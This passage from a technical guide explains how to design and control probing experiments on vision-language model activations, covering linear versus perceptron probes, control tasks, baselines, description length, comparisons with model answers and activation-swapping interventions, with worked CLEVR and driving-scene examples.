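- **Output.** Passing the final-layer vector at the last position through the model's remaining steps should reproduce the first token of its actual reply.

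## Choosing the probe and its controls

After saving the activations, the researcher chooses a classifier to train on them. Most studies use either a linear probe, softmax(*Wh* + *b*), or a multilayer perceptron, a small neural network with one or more hidden layers. The choice matters because a flexible probe can compute an answer that the model never computed.

### What a perceptron can do that a linear probe can't

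A perceptron with one hidden layer has the form

softmax(*W*₂ ReLU(*W*₁*h* + *b*₁) + *b*₂)

*W*₁ and *b*₁ turn the activation into a new list of numbers, the hidden units, and ReLU replaces every negative number in that list with zero. Without ReLU, the two matrices would act as a single matrix and the perceptron could do no more than a linear probe.

Suppose a toy model's activations consist of two numbers. The first is 1 if the prompt asks about the cylinder and −1 if it asks about the cube. The second is 1 if the scene has a green cylinder and a brown cube, and −1 if the colours are swapped.

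| Prompt asks about | Scene | Activation | Correct colour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cylinder | Green cylinder, brown cube | (1, 1) | Green |
| Cube | Green cylinder, brown cube | (−1, 1) | Brown |
| Cylinder | Brown cylinder, green cube | (1, −1) | Brown |
| Cube | Brown cylinder, green cube | (−1, −1) | Green |

This model has stored the question and the scene side by side, but it hasn't computed the colour of the object in question. A linear probe predicts green when *w*₁*x* + *w*₂*y* + *b* is positive, where *x* and *y* are the two numbers. The scores for the two green rows add up to 2*b*, and so do the scores for the two brown rows. To get all four rows right, the first total would have to be positive and the second negative, so a linear probe gets at most three right.

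With only two hidden units, ReLU(*x* + *y*) and ReLU(−*x* − *y*), a perceptron can classify every row correctly. The units' values are (2, 0) and (0, 2) on the green rows and (0, 0) on both brown rows, so their sum minus 1 is 1 for green and −1 for brown. But the lookup is done by the perceptron rather than the model, so the perceptron's score is not evidence for the object claim.

The main argument for linear probes is that they can recover the target's colour only if the model has already combined the question with the scene. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues argue for larger probes in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020), but grant that a simple one may show whether later parts of a network could easily use the information.

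The argument for perceptrons is that a model may encode a property non-linearly. Hewitt and Liang trained probes to find the word that a given word in a sentence depends on grammatically. A perceptron scored 92.3%, against 89.0% for a bilinear probe, the nearest equivalent of a linear probe for pairs of words. The later layers of a network are non-linear, so they may be able to use information that a linear probe misses.

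*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026), a survey of interpretability research, recommends the simplest adequate probe and urges caution when a perceptron succeeds where a linear probe fails. In a colour study, it makes sense to use the linear probe for the main result and report a perceptron beside it. If only the perceptron succeeds, the researcher can claim that the colour is computable from the activations, which is a weaker claim than saying that the model has linked the colour to the target.

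### Hewitt and Liang's control task

Hewitt and Liang wanted to know how much of a probe's accuracy could come from memorisation. They trained probes to predict parts of speech from the activations of ELMo, an older language model, using 45 labels such as singular noun and adverb. A probe could do well by recognising each word from its activation and remembering the word's usual label.

Their control task therefore gives every distinct word one random label and keeps it for all occurrences. If "cat" is labelled "adverb", it has that label in every training and test sentence. A probe can succeed only by recognising the word and memorising its label. Selectivity is accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on this control task.

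| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Linear, with dropout | 97.1 | 67.3 | 29.8 |
| Perceptron, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Perceptron, 1,000 hidden units, with dropout | 97.5 | 93.4 | 4.1 |
| Perceptron, 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The large perceptron beats the linear probe by 0.1 points on the real task and by 21.6 points on the control task. Its small advantage in reading parts of speech may therefore come from its greater ability to memorise. The linear probe also memorised a good deal, since its 71.2% accuracy on the control task is far above chance.

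### Setting the width and the penalty

Cutting the hidden layer of Hewitt and Liang's perceptron from 1,000 units to 10 made it considerably more selective and barely reduced its accuracy on the real task. Weight decay, a penalty on large weights, also helped at the right strength. Training on 4,000 or 400 sentences instead of 39,832 helped too, although it lowered accuracy on the grammatical-dependency task. Dropout, which sets some of a probe's inputs and hidden units to zero at random during training, did not reliably make perceptrons more selective. Stopping training early made little difference on the part-of-speech task.

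In *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes*, Zhu and Rudzicz (2020) tried more than 10,000 settings on another language model, multilingual BERT. They too found that smaller probes were generally better and that a little weight decay helped.

For a CLEVR study, the researcher can compare a linear probe with perceptrons of 10, 50 and 250 hidden units on the validation images, then keep the simplest one whose accuracy is within about a percentage point of the best. With 4,096-dimensional activations and eight colours, a perceptron with 10 hidden units has 41,058 parameters, not many more than the linear probe's 32,776. A perceptron with 1,000 hidden units has about 4.1 million.

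Weight decay adds (α/2) × (the sum of the squared weights) to the training loss, so a larger α forces the weights to be smaller. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, a study of language models that reason step by step, Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026) tried eight values of α from 0.0001 to 1,000. They standardised the activations so that the penalty applied equally to every dimension, then chose α by nested cross-validation. Their control probes reused the α chosen for the real task. This is sensible because a control with a different penalty measures the capacity of a different probe.

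### Why shuffled labels don't measure capacity

Some studies use a simpler control, which is to shuffle the labels across items and retrain the probe. This resembles Hewitt and Liang's control task but measures something else.

Suppose a probe predicts label *j* for a share *q*ⱼ of the test items, and a share *p*ⱼ of the test items have that label. If the researcher permutes the test labels at random, each prediction of *j* is right with probability *p*ⱼ. The expected accuracy is therefore

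Σ *q*ⱼ*p*ⱼ

This expected test accuracy is an average of the label shares, so it can't exceed the largest of them. With eight equally common colours, it is 12.5% for every probe. A linear probe on activations of 4,096 numbers can usually fit 3,000 training items perfectly whatever their labels are, but it will still average 12.5% on the test items, as will a perceptron with a million hidden units. In CLEVR's number set, the limit is 35%, the share of the most common count.

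Hewitt and Liang's control task can detect memorisation because each word keeps its label from training to test. They note that this differs from earlier experiments that randomised labels separately for each example. Barez and colleagues describe a control task simply as one that "assigns random labels to inputs", which could mean either design. A reader who sees high selectivity in a published study should check which design the study used.

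Shuffled labels are still useful for checking the chance level and the scoring code. If the researcher repeats the whole procedure on shuffled labels, including the choice of layer and token position, an average score above the expected limit shows that choosing the layer and position has inflated the score.

The other weakness is that shuffling breaks every link between the label and the input, including links that have nothing to do with vision. Suppose a probe can predict the colour 60% of the time from the wording of the questions alone. It needs no information from the picture to reach that score, but the shuffled control scores only 12.5%, and the 47.5-point gap looks like strong evidence that the activations carry such information.

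### A control task for CLEVR

In CLEVR, the natural counterpart of a word is an object type. The researcher randomly assigns each of the 96 types one of the eight colour names as its label, using each name for exactly 12 types to keep the labels balanced. The small green metal cylinder might get "purple" and the small green rubber cylinder "red", and they keep these labels in every scene.

The researcher then relabels each item according to its target's type and trains the same probe on the same activations. With 3,000 training items, each type occurs about 31 times, which is enough for a probe to learn the assignment if it has the capacity. A single random assignment might be unusually easy or hard, so it is worth averaging the results over about five.

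A linear probe should struggle with this task if the model encodes attributes additively, meaning that each activation is the sum of four vectors, one each for the target's shape, size, material and colour. Every score the probe computes is then also a sum of four contributions, one per attribute.

| | Metal | Rubber |
|---|---|---|
| Green | purple | red |
| Brown | red | purple |

The cells show the random labels. The two types labelled "purple" contain green, brown, metal and rubber once each, and so do the two labelled "red". For any linear probe, the purple score minus the red score therefore adds up to the same total over each pair. Labelling all four types correctly would require a positive total for the purple pair and a negative total for the red pair, so no linear probe can do it, as in the toy example above.

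A random assignment contains about ten of these contradictions on average, counting only groups of four types that vary in two attributes. Very few assignments contain none, so a linear probe can rarely fit a whole assignment, but it can still fit part of one. For example, a rule that gave each colour the most common label among its 12 types would score about 28%. A control accuracy well above 12.5% therefore doesn't indicate a mistake.

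A perceptron can fit every assignment if its hidden layer is wide enough. As long as each attribute value can be read linearly, one hidden unit can compute

ReLU(small + green + metal + cylinder − 3)

where each word stands for 1 if the target has that value and 0 if it doesn't. The unit gives 1 for the small green metal cylinder and 0 for the other 95 types. With 96 such units, the output layer can attach any label to any type.

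Low selectivity means something slightly different here than in Hewitt and Liang's study. Their probe could recognise "cat" and supply "noun" from memory, because a word's identity is distinct from its part of speech. In CLEVR, a probe that recognises the small green metal cylinder has already detected that it is green. Low selectivity is a concern here because a probe flexible enough to learn 96 arbitrary labels is also flexible enough to match the prompt to the scene by itself, like the perceptron in the toy example.

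### Shuffling within question templates

Neither of these controls tests whether the wording of the questions predicts the answer. Mehrafarin and Konstas solved a similar problem with a restricted shuffle. They recorded the activations of two language models during step-by-step reasoning and inserted each activation into a second run where the model had to answer directly. Their probes predicted whether that run would give the correct answer. Inserting activations from early in the reasoning produced correct answers more often than inserting later ones, so a probe could have scored well just by detecting an activation's position in the reasoning.

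They therefore shuffled the real labels among activations at the same position. This kept each position's success rate exactly the same and left position as the only property of an activation that could help predict its label. For Llama 3.1 8B, the real probes had an average AUROC of 0.836 over 25 tasks, compared with 0.552 for the control. For Qwen 2.5 7B, the figures were 0.796 and 0.532. On one task that involves judgements about causes, Qwen's real probe was only 0.042 above the control.

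For CLEVR, the researcher replaces positions with question templates:

1. Group the items by template and by how many of the template's slots the question fills.
2. Shuffle the true labels within each group, separately for the training, validation and test images.
3. Train the same kind of probe on the shuffled labels, with the same penalty.
4. Repeat with several shuffles and average the test accuracies.

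Suppose one template has 60 questions with the answer "green" and 40 with "brown", and another has 20 with "green" and 80 with "brown". Over all 200 questions, "brown" is correct 60% of the time, so an ordinary shuffled-label control can't average more than 60%. After a within-template shuffle, a probe can still predict "green" for the first template and "brown" for the second, which is right 70% of the time. If a probe trained on the real labels scores 72%, it is 12 points above the ordinary control but only 2 points above the within-template one.

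This control complements the question-only baseline by measuring how much of the wording the chosen probe can recover from the model's own activations. If the groups are too broad, differences in wording within a group may still predict the answer in the real data, and the control won't detect them. The shuffle may have no effect if the groups are too narrow, because an item alone in its group keeps its true label. Most CLEVR questions occur only once, so grouping by exact wording would leave most labels unchanged.

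The shuffle also breaks the link between the label and everything in the picture, including confounds such as the number of objects. The researcher can test for this confound by adding object count to the grouping.

### Control accuracy also depends on the activations

Selectivity is easiest to interpret if accuracy on the control task reflects only the probe. Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022) tested this assumption in *Probing via Prompting* by training probes on GPT-2 and on a copy with randomly reset parameters. Both tasks used parts of speech.

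| Probe | Trained, real task | Trained, control task | Reset, real task | Reset, control task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 89.56 | 48.75 | 38.84 | 35.76 |
| Perceptron | 94.01 | 69.58 | 47.89 | 45.71 |

Control accuracy fell by 13 points for the linear probe and 24 for the perceptron from one copy to the other, so it doesn't come from the probe alone. Although the labels were random, a probe can only memorise them for words it can tell apart.

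The objection applies to the 96-type control as well. The argument that a linear probe can't fit most assignments assumes additive encoding. If a model gave each object type its own direction, a linear probe could fit all 96 labels. Real models may fall between these cases, since Uselis and colleagues found that CLIP's vector for "red cube" contains something beyond "red" plus "cube". High control accuracy from a linear probe may therefore mean that the model represents combinations of attributes.

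Hewitt and Liang treated accuracy as depending on both the probe and the representation. Their linear probe's control accuracy was 71.2% on ELMo's first layer and 65.2% on its second, and they took the difference as a sign that individual words were harder to identify in the second layer. Selectivity is a fair way to compare two probes on the same activations, because the representation doesn't change. It is less suitable for ranking layers or models, so researchers making those comparisons should report the real and control accuracies separately.

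The reset model also shows why comparing the two scores is useful. Its real and control accuracies differ by only 2 to 3 points, as we would expect if the probes could use little besides the word's identity. On the trained model, they differ by 24 points for the perceptron and 41 for the linear probe.

### Untrained models and raw pixels

Alain and Bengio's digit experiment showed that probes can do well even on a network with random parameters, so an untrained model is a useful baseline. The probe's score on this baseline depends heavily on which parameters the researcher resets. Hewitt and Liang kept ELMo's trained word vectors but processed them with untrained layers. Linear probes scored 96.3% on this version, against 97.2% and 96.6% on the two trained layers. When Li and colleagues reset all of GPT-2, the linear probe's score fell by more than 50 points.

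This baseline has at least two versions for a VLM. The researcher can reset only the language model, keeping the trained vision encoder and projector, to measure what the language model's training contributed. Alternatively, they can reset the whole network to measure how much of the probe's performance comes from the image and the architecture. Both versions should use the same images, prompts and token positions, and several random seeds. Random parameters can produce activations on a very different scale, so standardising the activations and choosing the penalty afresh makes the comparison fairer.

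The raw-pixel baseline leaves out the network. A 336 × 336 picture contains 338,688 colour values, too many for a probe trained on a few thousand scenes, so the researcher can average them over a 24 × 24 grid to get 1,728. If the main probe reads only the patches that cover the target, the matching baseline uses three numbers, the average red, green and blue values inside the target's box.

Those three numbers may be enough to identify most CLEVR colours. A colour probe on the target's patches could therefore score close to 100% just because the encoder has preserved information that was easy to read from the input. That is still worth knowing, but it isn't evidence that the encoder has learned to recognise colour. Shape and material should be much harder to read from average pixel values, so a high score for them would be more informative about the encoder.

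Pixels alone can't show which object the prompt describes, so a comparison with activations at the last prompt position requires adding a list of the prompt's words to the pixel values. A linear probe on this combined input has the same limitation as in the toy example. If a linear probe on the activations does much better, the model has probably partly matched the words to the picture.

### Measuring effort with description length

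When two probes reach about the same accuracy, one may have needed far more data or a far more complicated rule. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, proposed a measure that includes this effort. The description length is the number of bits needed to send all the labels to a receiver who has only the activations.

If a probe gives the correct label a probability of *p*, transmitting that label costs −log₂ *p* bits, so a probability of one half costs 1 bit and a quarter costs 2. But the receiver doesn't have the probe, so its cost has to count as well. The simpler of Voita and Titov's two methods, the online code, does this indirectly. The sender transmits the labels in blocks, and after each block both sides train the same probe on everything sent so far and use it for the next block. The total is

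*L* = *t*₁ log₂ *K* − Σ log₂ *p*ᵢ(*y* | *h*)

*K* is the number of labels, and *t*₁ is the size of the first block, which is sent before any probe has been trained. The sum runs over all later items, *y* is an item's label, and *p*ᵢ is the probe trained on all the blocks before the one containing that item.

Suppose a dataset has 3,000 items, each labelled with one of eight colours. Without a probe, each label takes log₂ 8 = 3 bits to encode, so the full set takes 9,000 bits. The table compares two layers.

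| Block | Items | Bits per label, layer A | Bits per label, layer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 375 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | 375 | 1.6 | 2.4 |
| 3 | 750 | 0.8 | 1.6 |
| 4 | 1,500 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Total bits | | 2,925 | 3,825 |

The probes perform equally well by the last block, but the one on layer A needed less data to reach that level. Dividing 9,000 by the totals gives compression ratios of about 3.1 and 2.4.

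Voita and Titov's other method, the variational code, counts the bits needed to describe the probe's weights as well as the labels. It also removes unneeded hidden units from the probe. On ELMo's first layer, a perceptron that started with two hidden layers of 1,000 units each kept 55 and 35 units for the real parts of speech, but 272 and 260 for the control task.

Description length separated real from random labels even when accuracy did not. On ELMo's context-free word vectors, a large perceptron scored 93.7% on the real task and 96.3% on the control task, but under the online code the real labels took 173 kilobits and the random ones took 302. Voita and Titov repeated the comparison with perceptrons of ten different sizes and depths. Accuracy was higher on the control task for eight of them, while description length was shorter on the real task for all ten. Description length also separated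 a trained ELMo from a version with random layers. For parts of speech in the first layer, the labels took 192 kilobits with the trained model and 294 with the random one, while the accuracies were 97.8% and 95.7%.

A short description length does not rule out confounds, because a probe that quickly learns a wording shortcut will also compress the labels well. Description length also depends on the number of items and the mix of labels, so comparisons require the same items in the same order. In a CLEVR study, all questions about one image should go in the same block, just as they should stay on the same side of a train/test split.

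### The information-theoretic objection

Pimentel and colleagues reject the idea that a probe should be simple. They define probing as estimating the mutual information between the label *T* and the activation *R*, which is how much knowing the activation reduces uncertainty about the label:

*I*(*T*; *R*) = *H*(*T*) − *H*(*T* | *R*)

*H*(*T*) is the uncertainty about the label beforehand, which is 3 bits for eight equally common colours, and *H*(*T* | *R*) is the uncertainty that remains. Apart from sampling error, a probe's cross-entropy can't be lower than *H*(*T* | *R*). If a linear probe has a cross-entropy of 0.8 bits on unseen items, the activations carry at least 2.2 bits about the colour. If a perceptron has a cross-entropy of 0.5 bits, they carry at least 2.5 bits, which is a better estimate. On this view, the researcher should always use the best-performing probe, and there is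 no difference between a probe that has learned the task and a representation that encodes the answer.

Pimentel and colleagues doubt the purpose of probing for the same reason. As long as no two inputs produce identical activations, the activations contain exactly as much information as the input. In the toy example, the question and the scene together determine the target's colour, so the activations must contain it too, and the perceptron only confirms this. With a rendered scene, we also know in advance that the picture contains the colour.

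They also point out that a lookup table with no trained parameters can solve a control task by returning the label it saw for each word in training. Choosing probes for selectivity therefore penalises memorisation, which they consider a legitimate part of knowing a language. For CLEVR, the lookup table would need 96 rows.

Zhu and Rudzicz reply that the distinction is real because a probe's cross-entropy depends both on how much information the activations contain and on how well the probe has learned to use it. They also argue that selectivity and the alternative control proposed by Pimentel and colleagues lead to nearly the same choice of probe. They say that the two criteria "highly agree", but the rank correlations are only 0.09 to 0.16. Their mathematical argument also assumes that control labels are independent of the activations, which Li and colleagues' experiment gives good reason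 to doubt.

The two sides are closer than they seem, because Pimentel and colleagues accept that the interesting question may be how easily a probe can extract the information. They call for a rigorous definition of ease, and their results illustrate the need for one. In six of eleven languages, their estimates implied that BERT's activations contained less information about parts of speech than simple word vectors did. Their theory rules this out, and they attribute the estimates to the difficulty of training good probes with limited data. If the goal is to measure ease of extraction, limits on the probe's size, training data or description length are part of the definition of ease.

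### A minimum set of controls

For a colour study on CLEVR, a linear probe with a tuned penalty and the five controls below are a reasonable minimum. All five controls use the same data split as the main probe, and only the untrained-model and raw-pixel controls need new inputs.

| Control | Explanation it can rule out | What it can't detect |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffled labels | The score comes from a wrong chance level, a scoring error or the search for the best layer | Shortcuts of any kind, or the probe's capacity to memorise |
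| Within-template shuffle | The wording of the question predicts the answer | Confounds in the picture |
| 96-type control task | The probe is flexible enough to learn almost any rule about the target's attributes | Shortcuts that a simple rule can use |
| Untrained model | The picture and the network's architecture are enough to produce the score | Whether the trained model uses the information |
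| Raw pixels, with the prompt's words where needed | The answer is already easy to read from the input | Shortcuts that only the network's activations make easy to read |

Description length is worth adding when the study compares layers or models with nearly equal accuracies. Barez and colleagues also recommend repeating the analysis with different random seeds and data splits, which applies to the controls as well as the main probe.

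## What a probe's accuracy says about the model

Suppose a linear probe reads the small cylinder's colour from the activations at the last prompt position with 90% accuracy, and the controls rule out shortcuts and memorisation. The activations then contain information about the colour, but the probe's accuracy alone doesn't show that the model uses this information in its answers. Nor does a probe's failure alone show that the model lacks the information.

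### What a successful probe leaves open

The step from a successful probe to a model that uses the colour depends on four premises:

1. The probe's accuracy comes from the colour itself and not from a confound.
2. The model's later layers respond to the colour in the form that the probe detects.
3. They take it from the layer and position that the researcher probed.
4. It affects the answer to the question in the prompt.

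The controls in a probing study test only the first premise. The second can be false because a probe learns whichever rule best predicts the labels, while the weights of the later layers are fixed. Suppose two numbers in an activation differ between green and brown cylinders, and the next layer multiplies the second number by zero. A probe that uses only the second number could be right every time, but changing that number would never change the model's answer.

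Models can also encode properties that their training task doesn't require, as Ravichander and colleagues found in *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020). A network trained only to name shapes could likewise keep each object's colour, because the colour is in the picture and nothing in the training forces the network to discard it. *Decoder-as-a-Probe* cites Belinkov's review, *Probing Classifiers* (2021), for the same distinction between what a linear rule can recover and what the model uses.

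Whether the last premise holds depends on the prompt. If the prompt is "Is there a small cylinder in the image?", a model could encode "green" at the last position and still answer "yes" without using the color.

In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) tested whether BERT, an older language model, uses the properties that probes can read from its activations. They removed properties such as part of speech from the activations and measured how much this affected BERT's ability to predict words. A probe's accuracy on a property did not correlate with the property's importance for predicting words. Probe accuracies of 95% on colour and 80% on material are therefore no evidence that a model relies more on colour.

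### What a failed probe leaves open

For a failed probe to suggest that the colour is absent from the model's activations, the picture must show the colour clearly, the probe must read the positions that hold it, the colour must be in a form that the probe can detect, and the probe's training must find the right rule.

A probe can score close to chance even when the encoder's output contains the information being probed. Theodoridis and colleagues simulated street scenes in which a truck ahead has its left or right blinker on. For Ovis2.5, a small VLM, a probe on the average of the encoder's final patch vectors was right 57.7% of the time at a distance of five metres, not far above the 50% expected from guessing. The model itself answered every test question correctly. Its language model receives the picture only through the encoder, so the encoder's output must have contained information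 about which blinker was on.

Averaging over the whole picture had hidden the information the probe was testing for. When the researchers averaged the left and right halves separately and joined the two vectors, probe accuracy in Ovis2.5's encoder reached about 92%.

A probe's failure is more informative at the last position after the final layer and its normalisation, because only a linear step remains before the model's word scores. Theodoridis and colleagues argue that information which is not linearly encoded there can't influence the output. When each answer corresponds to one word, the model's choice between those words is a linear rule, so the best possible linear probe must be at least as accurate as the model. Comparing their accuracies can therefore reveal a badly trained probe. DriveFusionQA, a VLM adapted for driving, counted pedestrians correctly 83.4% of the time, but the probe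 on the same activations scored 82.2%, so its training had missed a slightly better linear rule.

### Comparing the probe with the model's answers

A researcher can record, for every test item, whether the probe and the model are right. There are four possible combinations.

| | Model answers correctly | Model answers wrongly |
|---|---|---|
| **Probe predicts correctly** | The model may have used the encoded property. It may also have used information from elsewhere or guessed correctly. | The property may be readable without reaching the answer. The prompt or a bias towards one answer may be at fault, or the probe may have guessed correctly. |
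| **Probe predicts wrongly** | The information may be at another position or in another form. The wording may also give the answer away. | The property may not be encoded, or the picture may not show it clearly. The model may also have located the wrong object. |

Overall accuracies don't show how often the probe and the model are right on the same items. If each is right on 800 of 1,000 items, both could be right on anywhere from 600 to 800. If their errors were unrelated, we would expect 640. A higher number suggests that their errors are related, but the pictures could be the reason. When another object hides most of the cylinder, both the probe and the model are likely to fail, whether or not the model uses the activations that the probe reads.

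It also helps to check whether the probe and the model give the same wrong colour. If errors were spread evenly over the seven wrong colours, the two would agree on about 14% of the items where both are wrong. Much higher agreement suggests a shared cause. For example, if both report brown for the green cylinder, the model may have confused the cylinder with the brown cube in an earlier layer. Even then, the model's answer might not depend on the activations that the researcher probed.

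The probe also has the advantage of being trained on hundreds of labelled examples of the task, which it can use to set its threshold, while the model has only the prompt. Suppose a model's score for "left" exceeds its score for "right" by 3 when the left blinker is on and by 1 when the right one is on. The model always answers "left" and is correct half the time. A probe that predicts "left" only when the difference exceeds 2 is always correct. The model has encoded which blinker is on, and this affects its answer scores, but not enough to change the answer.

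### The driving-scene study

Theodoridis and colleagues call a wrong answer a *perceptual failure* when the model's last layer does not linearly encode the required information, and a *cognitive failure* when it does. They compared probes with the models' answers in five VLMs, including one in two training variants. All had fewer than 4 billion parameters. They trained the probes on images from some simulated towns and tested them on images from another, with 50 test images for each class at each distance.

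For this comparison, the researchers trained probes on only the final activation at the last position, from which the model chooses its answer. The table gives the results for the truck's blinkers at five metres.

| Model | Model's answers | Probe at the last position | Probe on averaged encoder patches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ovis2.5 | 100.0% | 100.0% | 57.7% |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 100.0% | 99.9% | 52.8% |
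| VST-RL | 81.0% | 99.7% | 55.9% |
| VST-SFT | 58.0% | 98.1% | 55.7% |
| InternVL3.5-2B | 50.0% | 99.9% | 53.9% |
| DriveFusionQA | 50.0% | 89.2% | 55.2% |

InternVL3.5 is the clearest example of cognitive failure. A linear probe distinguished the blinkers almost perfectly, but the model's answers were no better than guessing. The two VST models differ in that VST-RL had an additional stage of reinforcement learning. Their probe scores are almost the same, but their answer accuracy differs by 23 points, so the extra training probably improved how the model turned the information into an answer.

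The results were different for a pedestrian's walking direction. The models answered correctly 45% to 53% of the time, and the probes scored only 60.5% to 66.7%. This is closer to perceptual failure, although the probes did recover some information. The two kinds of failure have no sharp boundary, so researchers who use these terms should state how high a probe has to score for the information to count as encoded.

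The classification also depends on the prompt. The main test listed the possible answers and asked for one word. When the researchers left out the list and compared the probabilities of the possible answers, blinker accuracy fell from 100% to 50% for Ovis2.5 and to 52% for Qwen3-VL. With only the second method, they would have seen what looked like cognitive failure in both models.

Answer wording may explain part of the gap. Suppose an image has no pedestrians and the model gives "One" a probability of 0.25, "Zero" 0.20, "None" 0.18 and "No" 0.17. Its answer is "One", although it has given 0.55 to words that mean there are none. The researchers trained sparse classifiers on the scores of all possible next words and found that, in many cases, words similar in meaning to the possible answers could close most of the gap. But some of the selected words had nothing to do with the question, including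 a Chinese phrase for "deputy director". Some of the selections may be accidental, because the classifiers had about 150,000 words and word pieces to choose from and only 24 images per class.

The encoding weakened with distance. Probes for the presence of a pedestrian or traffic barrel were nearly perfect at 5 to 20 metres but less accurate at 30 to 50 metres. At 30 metres, the box around a pedestrian measured 49 × 92 pixels, about 0.2% of the image. The language model recovered some of the lost accuracy, perhaps because the question specified what to look for. For the blinkers, it could do this only at short distances, apparently because the encoder retained too little information at 20 metres or more.

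A probe's low accuracy on distant objects may come from the image rather than the encoder, because a distant object covers fewer pixels. To separate the two causes, a researcher could train a probe or a small image classifier on an enlarged crop around the object. If that also fails, the image may not contain enough detail.

### Arrows in diagrams and simple drawings

*Signals Are Present, Predictions Fail* probed each position in diagrams of shapes connected by arrows. The models had the most difficulty with relations. Qwen3-VL-8B identified a shape's colour correctly 95.5% of the time and an arrow's colour 80.6% of the time. It scored only 53.9% on an arrow's direction and 55.9% on whether a path of two arrows connected two shapes, and guessing would score 50% on each. Probes recovered both properties above chance, which the researchers interpret as a gap between the models' internal signals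 and their answers.

The size of this gap is uncertain. The probe for the two-arrow path barely exceeded chance, and the study searched many positions for the best result. The direction question may also have confused the model, because it asks for the direction of the connection "between node A and node B" and offers "forward" and "backward" as answers without stating that forward means from A to B. A probe learns this convention from its labels. Wording is less likely to have confused the model on the path question, which asks whether there is a path "from node A to node B".

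Ravi Shankar Geetha and fellow students tested Qwen3-VL-4B on simple drawings and found mismatches in both directions. Their table gives the accuracy of the model's own multiple-choice answers, which was 96.8% for colour, 96.7% for count, 80.6% for shape and 51.2% for identifying which objects an arrow connects. They report the probe results only as curves for each layer.

The model answered questions about an arrow's direction correctly 92.1% of the time, while the probes stayed close to chance. A probe's failure therefore doesn't show that the model lacks the information. These probes used attention maps instead of activations, so the direction may have been represented elsewhere in the model. The probes did comparatively well at identifying which objects an arrow connects, and the model scored 51.2%. But the probes had an easier task, because the students split complex questions into several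 simpler labels and averaged the scores. The model's 51.2% is also well above chance if each question has four options plus "None", as in the students' example.

The students then tested the model on masked images. They made these by removing one object or relation from each scene and rendering it again, so half of their 5,424 images were masked.

| Question | Original pictures | Masked pictures | Change in points |
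|---|---|---|---|
| Count | 96.7% | 74.1% | −22.6 |
| Arrow direction | 92.1% | 76.4% | −15.7 |
| Colour | 96.8% | 97.4% | +0.6 |
| Shape | 80.6% | 82.5% | +1.9 |
| Relative position, no arrow | 61.8% | 64.5% | +2.7 |

The project reports each change as a percentage of the original score, so the fall for count is 23.4%. The students conclude that tasks whose accuracy hardly changed "bypass vision entirely".

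That conclusion doesn't follow. The students describe generating questions from each image's own record, which suggests that the correct answers matched the masked pictures. If so, a model that examined the pictures carefully would score about the same on both sets, as Qwen did for colour. If the answers instead came from the original pictures, a model that noticed the missing object would appear to make more mistakes. It would be more informative to select the pairs in which masking changes the correct answer and count how often the model's reply changes to match. Testing the model with a blank picture would show how often it can answer correctly from the wording alone.

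### Changing the activations to test use

Masking changes the picture, so it affects every stage of the model. To find out whether the model uses information at a particular layer and position, the researcher has to change the activations there. The researcher should use a prompt whose answer depends on the property, such as "What colour is the small cylinder?"

One method is to remove the direction that the probe uses. For a probe that separates two colours, let *w* be its weight vector, scaled to length one. The edited activation is

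*h* − (*w* · *h*)*w*

If *w* is (0.6, 0.8) and *h* is (2, 1), then *w* · *h* is 2 and the edited activation is (0.8, −0.6). The product of *w* with every edited activation is zero, so the old probe can no longer distinguish the colours. A new probe might still distinguish them using another direction, so the researcher trains and removes further probes until new ones score at chance, then runs the rest of the model on the edited activations. As a control, the researcher removes the same number of random directions instead.

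This is the reasoning behind Elazar and colleagues' amnesic probing, which judges a property's importance by the effect of removing it. If accuracy on the colour question falls much further than in the control, the model probably uses the removed information. However, removal alone doesn't predict which wrong answer the model should give.

Changing green to red allows a more specific prediction. *Counterfactual Interventions Reveal the Causal Effect of Relative Clause Representations* (2021) takes this approach with language models. It criticises earlier methods for either only removing information or using gradient-based edits that were powerful but harder to control. With rendered scenes, the researcher can get the replacement activations from a second picture:

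1. Render the scene once with a green cylinder and once with a red one, keeping everything else the same.
2. Run the model on both pictures with the colour question and save the activations at the cylinder's patches in one layer.
3. Run the green scene again, but replace those activations with the ones from the red scene.
4. Check whether the answer changes from "green" to "red".

As a control, the researcher can copy the same number of patches from another part of the red scene. If copying the cylinder's patches changes the answer to "red" and copying the other patches does not, the answer depends on information at the cylinder's patches that differs between the two scenes.

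The swap replaces the whole activation, so it doesn't test whether the model uses the probe's direction. To test that, the researcher changes only the part along *w*:

*h*(green) + (*w* · *h*(red) − *w* · *h*(green))*w*

If the full swap changes the answer and this smaller one doesn't, the model is using the colour information mostly through other directions.

### Swapping the links between objects and text

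Saravanan, Tapaswi and Gandhi (2025), in *Investigating Mechanisms for In-Context Vision Language Binding*, used such interventions to study how LLaVA-OneVision-7B connects objects in a picture with statements in a text. In one example, the picture shows a green sphere and a red cube, and the text states that the green object contains item P and the red object contains item I. To answer the question "Which item does the sphere contain?", the model has to connect the sphere in the picture with "the green object" in the text.

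The researchers proposed that each object's activations contain a vector that marks it as the first or second object, and that the corresponding item has a matching vector. They estimated the difference between the two markers by averaging over pairs of scenes in which the same object appeared first in one scene and second in the other. They added this difference to the first object's activations and subtracted it from the second's. The table gives the share of questions for which the originally correct item still had the higher probability.

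| Activations changed | First object | Second object |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Objects in the picture | 0.00 | 0.05 |
| Items in the text | 0.05 | 0.00 |
| Objects and items together | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| Objects, with random vectors of the same length | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Changing either the objects or the items reversed nearly every answer, and changing both restored the original answers. General damage to the activations would not produce this pattern, and random vectors had no effect. The estimate of the difference used shapes, colours and item names that did not occur in the test, so the effect doesn't depend on particular objects.

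It is less clear what the marker encodes, because the two objects always stood in the same two places. The difference between "first" and "second" may therefore include location as well as order. Varying the positions across scenes would help separate order from location.

### Directions that read well but steer badly

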